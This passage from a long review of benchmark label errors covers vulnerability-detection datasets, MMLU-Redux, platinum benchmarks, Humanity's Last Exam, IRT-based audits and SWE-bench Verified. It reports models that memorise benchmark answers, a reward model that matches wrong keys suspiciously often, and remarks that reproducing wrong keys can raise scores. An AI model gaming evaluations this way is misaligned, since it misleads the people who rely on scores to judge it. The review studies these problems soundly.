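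These rules leave out commits that satisfy neither condition. The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions, fewer than BigVul or DiverseVul alone. It probably also underrepresents flaws that needed large repairs, so the rules improve the labels but introduce some selection bias.

The same team measured what share of vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data, ignoring spacing. It was 18.9% in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. They removed all such copies from PrimeVul.

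PrimeVul is also split by date. The oldest 80% is for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and functions from the same commit always go in the same set. With a random split, a model can train on the repaired version of a function and be tested on the vulnerable version. If a developer repaired several functions in the same way on the same day, it can also train on one and be tested on the others.

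The table shows the F1 of five language models for code.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.93 | 5.82 | 19.70 |
| CodeBERT | 62.88 | 4.49 | 20.86 |
| UniXcoder | 65.46 | 1.94 | 21.43 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.26 | 3.09 | 18.05 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.30 | 1.91 | 19.61 |

The paper's summary highlights StarCoder2's fall in F1 from 68 on BigVul to 3 on PrimeVul, but the model scores 18 when it is trained on PrimeVul, so the fairer comparison is between 68 and 18. Part of that gap comes from the smaller share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul. If StarCoder2's precision and recall on BigVul were equal, this change alone would lower its F1 only to around 60. The other 40 points or so must come from some mixture of duplicates, wrong labels that the model had learned to predict, the split by date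 and harder examples, whose effects the study did not measure separately.

Random splits can also overstate how well models work on new projects. When Chen and colleagues tested models in DiverseVul on projects absent from the training data, F1 fell from as much as 49 to about 9. The models may have learned the coding habits of particular projects, much as the COVID-19 models learned to recognise hospitals.

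Ding and colleagues also tested models on pairs consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. StarCoder2 classified both functions correctly in 2.3% of pairs, while random guessing gets about a quarter right. It labeled both safe in 88% of pairs, so its low score is partly due to how rarely it flags anything. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, got 12.9% of pairs right when asked to reason step by step, and labeled both functions vulnerable in more than half. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

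### Functions without their surroundings

Correct labels would not help if the function alone doesn't show whether it is vulnerable. One function in DiverseVul divides by a number passed in by the code that calls it. If that number can be zero, an attacker can crash the program. If every caller first makes sure the number isn't zero, there is no vulnerability, but a reader who sees only this function can't tell whether the callers check.

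Risse and colleagues checked 300 functions and found that 151 were really vulnerable. A reader needed to see other code to be sure of any of the 151. Most of the vulnerabilities depended on what another function does or on the values that callers pass in. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe and, for 82 of them, were able to invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

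They conclude that nobody can soundly evaluate detectors on isolated functions. That goes somewhat too far, because a prediction can be useful without being certain. For example, a missing length check makes a flaw more likely, even though the function's callers might check the length themselves. But the missing context does limit how high a detector can legitimately score, which makes an F1 of 96 even harder to believe.

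To see whether models could be scoring well for other reasons, the researchers trained a simple classifier whose only input was the number of times each word appears in a function. Without the order of the words, it could not detect whether a length check comes before or after the copying. The next table compares its F1 with that of the best published model. The third column shows the F1 from flagging every function, calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable in each dataset.

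| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable (%) | Flagging everything | Word counts | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5 | 9 | 86 | 96 |
| Devign | 47.9 | 65 | 62 | 68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4 | 10 | 11 | 48 |

Some words, such as the name of an unsafe copying function, are legitimate warning signs, but they cannot plausibly explain an F1 of 86 on BigVul. The classifier must have relied on shortcuts, and duplicates in the training data probably helped it.

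The other two results are weaker evidence. On Devign, the word-count classifier's accuracy of 63% shows that it learned something, because calling everything safe would give about 52%. Its F1 of 62 is not evidence of learning, since flagging everything as vulnerable would score slightly higher. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, which suggests that the models there had to use something more, though it could still be a more complicated shortcut.

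### Noise in training labels and noise in test labels

People often answer complaints about labels by saying that neural networks can learn from very bad ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. A network trained on this mixture still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

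This works because random errors spread evenly over the wrong answers. If pictures of a 3 get 101 labels, one deliberately correct and 100 random, the label "3" appears about 11 times and each other digit about 10 times. With enough pictures, the network learns to give the most common label. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With K classes and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of randomly wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two.

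Even where the reply holds, a network trained on noisier labels needs more correct labels as well as more data overall. In the MNIST experiments, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten noisy labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

Errors from the labelling rule depend on the code, whereas the proof and the experiments both assume that an error does not depend on the particular picture. The rule tends to mislabel functions that call a vulnerable function or sit close to one, and functions in projects whose developers tidy up other code while fixing a vulnerability. If most functions of a certain kind carry the wrong label, a network that learns the most common label for that kind will learn the wrong one, and collecting more data with the same rule will reinforce the error.

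Random label errors can cancel out in training, which averages over many examples. But a test compares each answer with a single label, so even a perfect model loses points where the label is wrong. Rolnick and colleagues used clean test sets, so their results don't apply to a benchmark whose test labels come from the same faulty rule as its training labels.

Zhang and Chen trained five detectors on the original labels, then scored them on both the original test labels and corrected ones. F1 was lower on the corrected labels for all five, on both BigVul and DiverseVul. For one of them, LineVul, precision on BigVul fell from 91% to 47%, while recall stayed at about 81%. LineVul's results imply that 38% of its alarms in the corrected test were on functions whose "vulnerable" label the researchers had overturned. It had learned to predict the rule's mistakes, which raised its score on the original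 test.

Retraining on corrected labels raised F1 on the corrected test for four of the five detectors on each dataset. But when the researchers left functions whose labels had been overturned out of the BigVul test, four of the five did better with the original training labels. So for functions that the rule had labelled correctly, the noisy training labels seem to have done little damage. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

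### Labels from running the code

The corrected labels came from running the functions. Zhang and Chen gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. For each one, the agent tried to rebuild the program as it was before the repair and find an input that triggers the flaw. It then ran the same input on the repaired version. It often detected flaws with a sanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory use while a program runs.

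A label counted as confirmed if the run exposed a real defect in that function. To overturn a label, the agent had to explain from the code why the label was wrong and show, among other things, that the program had executed the disputed lines and that the agent's tool could have detected the suspected flaw. Failing to find a defect was not enough on its own, because the agent might have tried the wrong inputs.

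| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels | Confirmed (%) | Overturned (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,900 | 40.5 | 43.4 | 16.1 |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7 | 10.6 | 33.7 |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

These figures fit the manual checks well. Two of the researchers also judged 581 of the agent's cases without knowing its decisions, and agreed with it on 545. On BigVul functions that Risse and colleagues had also judged, the agent agreed with them 77% of the time, about as often as Croft and colleagues had. In most of the disagreements, the agent had confirmed a function as vulnerable and Risse and colleagues had considered it safe. The agent accepted any real defect in a function, even if it was not the one that the commit was meant to fix.

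The audit cost about $60,000, or less than $2 per label, and took the agent about 20 minutes per label. Checking every "vulnerable" label in a large dataset is therefore now feasible. But the audit did not cover the "safe" labels, which are far more numerous. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which introduces the VulSpot dataset, warns that functions no commit has touched are only assumed to be safe. VulSpot records where each "safe" label came from, so users can restrict a test to repaired functions. It also grades its "vulnerable" labels as high, medium or low confidence, depending on how clearly the commit or CVE entry identifies the function.

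Other recent evaluations have replaced the yes-or-no question with other tasks. In *SEC-bench* (2025), an AI agent works with the whole program. To show that a flaw exists, the agent must supply an input that makes a sanitizer report the expected error, and to repair the flaw, it must change the code so that the same input no longer triggers that error. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) similarly counts a reported flaw only if the agent's input makes the program fail again in a separate run. *VulContextBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can find the surrounding code that matters for a vulnerability, and its makers checked every label.

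These tests avoid the missing-context problem because the agent can look at the rest of the program. But they introduce a selection bias, since sanitizers mainly catch memory errors and similar faults. A missing permission check can let an attacker read someone else's files without crashing the program or misusing memory. A high score on a benchmark that relies on sanitizers is therefore weak evidence that an agent can find such flaws.

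## Exam questions for language models: wrong answer keys

Developers test language models on thousands of exam questions and grade the responses against an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. Labels on vulnerable code are often wrong because a script assigned them. The answers in exam keys usually come from textbooks, question writers or annotators, and a smaller share of them is wrong. But the best models now score so high on many exams that errors in a few per cent of the key's answers can decide which model ranks first.

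### Label errors in ten standard test sets

Audits of older test sets showed how common wrong labels are. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined six image datasets, three text datasets and one audio dataset. One has 50 million drawings, too many to check by hand, so they used a method called confident learning to find labels that might be wrong.

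For each item, a model that has not trained on it estimates the probability of every possible label. The method compares these probabilities with the recorded labels to estimate what share of the labels is wrong. It then flags that share of the items, starting with those whose recorded label is least probable compared with the best alternative. If a picture labelled "tiger" gets a probability of 5% for "tiger" and 90% for "cheetah", it goes near the top of the list.

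Five workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at each flagged item and chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The recorded label counted as wrong unless at least three workers chose it alone. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers saw only a sample of the flagged items.

| Test set | Content | Items | Flagged items confirmed as errors (%) | Wrong labels in the whole set (%) |
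|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures | 10,000 | 20 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures | 10,000 | 26 | 5.85 |
| Caltech-256 | Pictures | 29,780 | 19 | 1.54 |
| ImageNet | Pictures | 50,000 | 54 | 5.83 |
| QuickDraw | Drawings | 50,426,266 | 75 | 10.12 |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 88 | 1.09 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 55 | 2.90 |
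| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 9,996,437 | 73 | 3.90 |
| AudioSet | Sounds | 20,371 | 90 | 1.35 |

The average error rate of 3.3% is a minimum, because it counts only errors among the items the method flagged. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found fault with 16% of the labels, which would bring ImageNet's total to about 20%. In more than half of those cases, though, the recorded label was right and a second label also fitted, so the total reaches 20% only if such labels count as errors.

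Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But it greatly changed their order on the 1,428 pictures for which most workers had agreed on a new label. On these pictures, NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled pictures at random to raise the share of these 1,428 in the test from 2.9%. When the share reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

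They suggest that large networks learn the annotators' regular mistakes, or that developers have favoured designs that score well on the original labels. The choice of pictures may also explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 had flagged the pictures, and the corrected label was the one it had predicted, which gives similar networks an advantage. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the first two places.

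Mueller has since reported that labels are far worse in public tests of data extraction, where a model pulls names, dates and amounts out of documents. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) found major errors in the recorded answers of every such dataset they studied. Both work for Cleanlab, whose products detect errors like these, so the company benefits from the finding.

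### MMLU-Redux

Students helped collect MMLU's questions from free online sources, including textbooks, exam papers and quizzes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, tracing questions to their original source where they could. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, contains 5,700 questions, each with a note on what, if anything, is wrong with it.

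More than 9% of the questions checked had an error. The estimate for all of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%, because larger subjects tend to have lower error rates. Virology was the worst subject, where 57 of the 100 questions had errors and about a third had a wrong answer key. For example, the answer marked correct for a question on how to prevent Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

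Many errors arose when someone copied questions from another format. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed the last option off the list. Other questions lost their right answer when five options were cut to four. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which it doesn't include. In one formal logic question, two options are equivalent formulas, but the key lists only one as correct.

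Three annotators checked the same questions in five of the worst subjects. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 1.0 on which formal logic questions had an error, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The error rates in those two subjects therefore depend somewhat on who checks the questions.

Gema and colleagues report that removing the faulty questions changed the ranking of models, but their most striking example is weak evidence. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th among more than 50 models on a public leaderboard. With the faulty questions removed, it tied for first with three others, but only ten models were compared. Those ten got between 37 and 40 of the 43 remaining questions right, and a difference of three questions could easily be due to chance.

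In another result, GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only the sound questions were counted. Faulty questions can't explain this drop, because even if GPT-4 had matched the answer key on every faulty question, at least 84% of the original questions would have to be faulty. A problem with how the software read GPT-4's answers is more likely.

In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key on faulty questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the questions. That explanation is plausible where the key is wrong, but less convincing where the question is only unclear, because a model can still guess the intended meaning. For example, many of the law questions are based on US law but don't specify the jurisdiction.

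### Platinum benchmarks

Developers tend to retire a benchmark once the best models reach 90% to 95%, assuming that the remaining errors are mostly faults in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on fifteen such benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave several leading models all of each benchmark's questions, or a random sample, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete questions. They call the results platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

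Poorly written questions were much more common than wrong keys. Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of the 300 questions they took from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and corrected the key of only one. One of the removed problems mentions ten cattle stalls at first and twenty later. In each of three reading tests, they removed between 41 and 86 of 250 questions, often because nobody could list all the acceptable answers. They removed 352 of the 600 questions they took from VQA v2.0, a test on images. One removed question asks whether a baby is wearing socks, which the photograph does not show.

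Leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K at the time, although 9% of the sampled questions were faulty. Even a model that got every sound question right would have needed to match the answer key on 44% of the faulty ones to score that high. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because a model may read an ambiguous question the way its writer did. But because models can match the key on faulty questions, subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% does not give the highest possible score.

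Even after the cleaning, no model got everything right on most of the fifteen benchmarks, and the remaining mistakes were real. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", then asks what "it" refers to. Most models chose the pen instead of the coffee. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so these examples are weak evidence about current models.

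The cleaning would have missed any wrong key that matched every model's answer, so the error counts are minimums. A perfect score on a cleaned test doesn't prove that a model is perfectly reliable. A model that gets all 274 remaining GSM8K questions right could still have a true error rate as high as 1.1% on such questions.

### Why wrong keys matter most near the top of the scale

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 6% of a test's questions, which is close to the estimate for MMLU. Model A gets 97% of the correctly keyed questions right and matches the wrong key on 5% of the rest. Model B gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and matches the wrong key on 40% of the rest, perhaps because it trained on a copy of the test.

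Model A: 0.94 × 97% + 0.06 × 5% = 91.5%

Model B: 0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 40% = 91.7%

B comes first although A is better, as in the earlier example of label errors that reverse a ranking. In general, if a share e of the keys is wrong, the worse model comes first when

e × (its lead in matching wrong keys) > (1 − e) × (its deficit on sound questions)

If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that trails another on the correctly keyed questions can outscore it overall only by matching the wrong keys more often, by about 16 percentage points for each point it trails. That lead can't exceed 100 points, so a model that trails by more than 6.4 points can't score higher overall. Models in the middle of the scale often differ by more than that. The best models are often only a point or two apart, so wrong keys could realistically reverse their order.

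The next table shows where models lose points on the same test if they match 5% of the wrong keys.

| Right answers on sound questions (%) | Score (%) | Points lost to real mistakes | Points lost to wrong keys | Share of lost points due to wrong keys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 5.7 | 13 |
| 80 | 75.5 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 23 |
| 90 | 84.9 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 38 |
| 97 | 91.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 67 |
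| 99 | 93.4 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 86 |

A developer who improves a model from 97% to 99% accuracy on sound questions removes two thirds of its real mistakes but raises its score by less than two points. At that level, the developer could gain more by training the model to reproduce the wrong keys, which are worth up to 5.7 points.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Harder questions postpone this problem only if their answer keys are right, and the answers to hard questions are difficult to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of questions at the limit of what experts know. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, mostly researchers, professors and people with graduate degrees. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the company Scale AI ran the project and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions.

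Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page by the exam's makers, explains how they chose the questions. Contributors submitted more than 70,000. A free-response question went on to human review only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than guessing. About 13,000 questions passed this filter.

This filter is more likely to keep questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. The human reviewers would have to catch most of them. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

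After the first release, the exam's makers paid people to report faulty questions until March 2025, removed those with confirmed errors and settled on 2,500 questions in April. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, then checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using both AI and human experts. It found that the published literature directly contradicts about 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

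Phan and colleagues, who made the test, report a lower figure. They had experts review a subset of health-related questions, and the experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as wrong, which is closer to FutureHouse's approach. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much disagreement is enough. A published paper that contradicts the key may be mistaken, and so may a single reviewer. But even 18% is a lot for a test of expert knowledge. If all of those answers are wrong, a model that always gives the correct answer would score 82% on that subset.

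These rates apply to chemistry, biology and health. Mathematics questions may have fewer errors because a reader can check a proof. Some uncertainty about the keys remains in every subject, and the published margins don't include it. The highest score on Scale's leaderboard is 54.8%, with a margin of 1.9 points for the sampling of questions. If 10% of all the keys were wrong and the model matched none of them, it would have correctly answered 60.9% of the questions with correct keys.

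The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, a version it keeps correcting with help from outside experts. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement to use once the best models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which faulty questions prevent higher scores. The Center has also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so comparing a model's scores on the two versions doesn't show how much the wrong answer keys mattered.

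### Finding wrong keys from the models' answers

Checking keys by hand is slow, but models' answers provide evidence about which keys are wrong. Stronger models normally match the key more often than weaker ones, but they match a wrong key less often because they are more likely to find the right answer.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used this pattern to audit seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total. Three have factual multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond (a selection of graduate-level science questions) and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. In the other four, each item has a request and two or four possible responses, and the key records which response is best. Developers use these four to test reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. The audit covered 114 models from 2023 to 2026, including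 six reward models.

Item response theory comes from research on school and university exams. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question together. The four-parameter version gives the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong from weak models. The probability approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. Ability, θ, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a four-option question with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, the probability rises from 34% at θ = −1 to 91% at θ = 1. If the key is wrong, c might be 0.5 and d might be 0, in which case the probability falls from 44% to 6% over the same range.

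Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which the models that did well also did well on similar items. Keeping these abilities fixed, they fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1, which keeps it from falling, and once with d = 0, which keeps it from rising. They flagged an item if the d = 0 curve fitted the models' answers better, and ranked the flagged items by how much better it fitted.

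They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they could fit. To check the ranking, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge the keys after reading arguments from other models for and against each one. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the top 200 to be mislabelled, not counting items on which it found both answers acceptable. If those count as faults too, 81% of all flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of the rest.

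A much simpler method does nearly as well. Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, and 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled. Most of the evidence comes from strong models disagreeing with the key, and the curve adds a modest improvement.

Fitting the curve isn't useful for items on which every model gives the same answer, so Land and Bikel separately reviewed 27 items on which every model except the reward models had disagreed with the key. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste.

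### Errors that pass from one benchmark to the next

Some of the wrong keys came from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The key is 150, because the original solution included only one apple a day for Nancy. The right answer, 240, isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version.

One item appears in three benchmarks, and its answer key is wrong in two of them. It asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls, and the answer in the original collection is 209.1 metres. The key became 198.7 metres when the question was converted to a ten-option format for MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, reuses the question and the MMLU-Pro key. It pairs a response that gives 198.7 metres with one that gives 202.7. Both are wrong,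 but a model loses a point if it doesn't prefer the first.

Adding options can also spoil a sound question. An MMLU question asks how viruses most commonly kill cells, and the keyed answer is that they trigger the cell to self-destruct. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra options that were meant to be wrong, including that the virus multiplies until the cell bursts. Land and Bikel point out that this answer is equally defensible. JudgeBench also includes this question.

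Other errors came from the rules that benchmark makers used to create items. RM-Bench has three versions of each response, from concise to elaborately formatted, and combines them into nine pairs, so one wrong label can appear nine times. The 95% figure is therefore less precise than 200 separate items would suggest, because several of the 200 may be variants of one mistake. RM-Bench's hardest pairs match a concise response that is meant to be right with a detailed one that is meant to be wrong, but the concise one is sometimes useless. In one pair, the prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The "right" response only restates the task, while the "wrong" one contains a working program.

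Translation introduces further errors. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples of Icelandic benchmarks by hand. None of the 250 items they checked from a machine-translated common-sense test were valid. In their sample of only 28 MMLU questions, less than 10% were valid. In a third benchmark, whose makers said they had not used machine translation, the right answer to one question is the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text uses the word for the bird. A clumsy translation does not always make the answer key wrong, since the question may still be understandable. The researchers found no severely flawed items in a common-sense test that people had translated and adapted.

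### A reward model that matches the wrong keys

Wrong keys can help show which models have learned a benchmark's answers, because ability alone does not lead a model to a wrong answer. On the flagged items in the preference benchmarks, most reward models matched the key about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched it 78% of the time. That model did not stand out this way on the factual questions.

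Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may include benchmark items or close variants of them. They may also have tuned their data and chosen between versions of the model with these benchmarks in mind. The developers have not released the training data, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. A third possibility is that the model applies the same poor rule as the benchmark makers, such as preferring a refusal whenever a request contains an alarming word. For example, one flagged key counts a refusal to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers as the better response.

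Whatever the cause, the advantage is large enough to affect a ranking. If 6% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that matches 78% of those wrong keys instead of 38% gains 2.4 percentage points.

### When strong models share a mistake

The method assumes that stronger models are more likely to be right. If they all choose the same plausible wrong answer while weaker models guess at random, a correct key produces the same falling curve as a wrong one. Suppose each of the ten strongest models has a 40% chance of choosing a particular wrong answer. At least eight of them will choose it about 1% of the time if they make mistakes independently, but 40% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

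Real models fall between these cases, because many were trained on similar data. Land and Bikel left out models whose results were too similar, but two models' results could still have a correlation as high as 0.78. The 114 models therefore provide less evidence than 114 independent ones would.

GPQA Diamond provides a partial check because it includes only questions that two experts answered correctly. Land and Bikel assumed that all its keys were right, and their method flagged six of 165 questions. Only one of the six was among the 200 most suspicious items, so false alarms of this kind seem to be rare there. But some of the six may not be false alarms. One asks which of four problems in genomics are the most common sources of errors that are hard to spot, and experts could reasonably disagree about the answer.

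GPT-5.4, which judged the suspicious items, was also one of the 114 models used to rank them. Leaving it out hardly changed the ranking, and it still judged 98% of the top 100 to be mislabelled, so its own answers did not drive the result. But GPT-5.4 could share a mistake with other strong models, which would both put a correctly labelled item on the list and lead GPT-5.4 to confirm it as mislabelled. The workers who checked the suspicious items from the ten older test sets confirmed only about half of them, although the items and the method were different.

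Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many real errors but sometimes supported the key when both responses were acceptable. They published no separate success rate based on human judgments. They recommend that people review the flagged items. If maintainers instead changed every key that differed from strong models' answers, the benchmark could no longer detect the mistakes those models share.

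## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: two coding benchmarks that failed audits

A coding benchmark grades answers with automatic tests instead of an answer key. Programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways, so the benchmark runs the changed program and checks how it behaves instead of comparing the model's code with a single correct answer. A test that rejects a correct fix or accepts a wrong one is a label error, like a mistake in an answer key.

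SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro work this way, and leading developers of language models have used both to report their progress in coding. Both take their tasks from a few software projects with public code, and both have many faulty tests, so they have all three problems Lones describes. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as its successor. In 2026 it abandoned both within about five months.

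### How a bug report becomes a task

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and uses the records of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users report a bug by opening an issue, a public post that describes the problem. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. The maintainers review the changes and, if they approve, merge them into the project's code.

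OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how this record becomes a task. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, the benchmark runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the developer's fixed version, so these tests should show whether the bug is gone. The second group passes on both versions, so a failure there means that the model broke something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

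The developers wrote the first group of tests to check their own fix, and had no reason to check that the tests would accept every other correct fix and reject every wrong one. In one task, the issue says that the machine learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, a model must make the library show a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion that the model can't see.

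To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three people judged each task, and one serious objection was enough to exclude it. The screening excluded 68.3% of the tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the verified ones. Some of this gain came from the verified tasks being easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible ones.

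### Small fixes in a few well-known projects

Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, list the number from each: 231 from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from Matplotlib, 32 from scikit-learn and 84 from the other seven projects together. If s is a project's share of the tasks, then

effective number of projects = 1 / (sum of all s²)

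The squared shares of the 12 repositories add up to 0.258, of which Django contributes 0.213. The effective number of repositories is therefore 1/0.258, or about 3.9, compared with 12 if all the shares were equal.

Suppose a model's true success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 10 points. The choice of projects then adds an error of 10 × √0.258 = 5.1 points to the model's score, as much as if the benchmark had 3.9 projects of equal size. The ordinary standard error for a score of 80% on 500 tasks is only 1.8 points because it ignores the choice of projects. A clustered standard error would account for it.

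The tasks are also small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, report that the screeners thought an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The screeners expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four of the shortest tasks took between 8 and 84 minutes, but four tasks are too few to say by how much.

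Brand and Denain attribute the tasks' small size to how the benchmark's makers chose them. The makers kept only merged changes that came with tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and screeners then removed issues with vague descriptions. Much of a software engineer's work involves vague requests and new features, but 87% of these tasks are bug fixes. This selection bias makes the benchmark easier than ordinary engineering work.

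### Fixes that the models remembered

All twelve projects are public and popular, so their code, issues and fixes are likely to be in the training data of most language models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a search for signs of this. GPT-5 questioned a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to recall the fix. GPT-5 could see the reference fix, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much.

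Each of the three models reproduced the fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one Django task, wrote out the task's description and the fix, including the new pattern for checking usernames. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorized, so this search shows contamination but not how much it raised the scores.

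GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. These account for 6.2 points of its score, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added such a setting around version 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, and a human expert on Django might know it too. Wherever the model learned it, its success depends on familiarity with Django, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a company's private code.

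### Tests that reject right fixes

For the same article, OpenAI audited the tests. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, accepting only one particular way of writing the fix. In one task, the model has to make a diagram tool in the Python checker Pylint use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before any test runs.

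In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. The description of one SymPy task says that a function for solving certain equations misses the solution zero. The developers had fixed this bug and two others in one pull request, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

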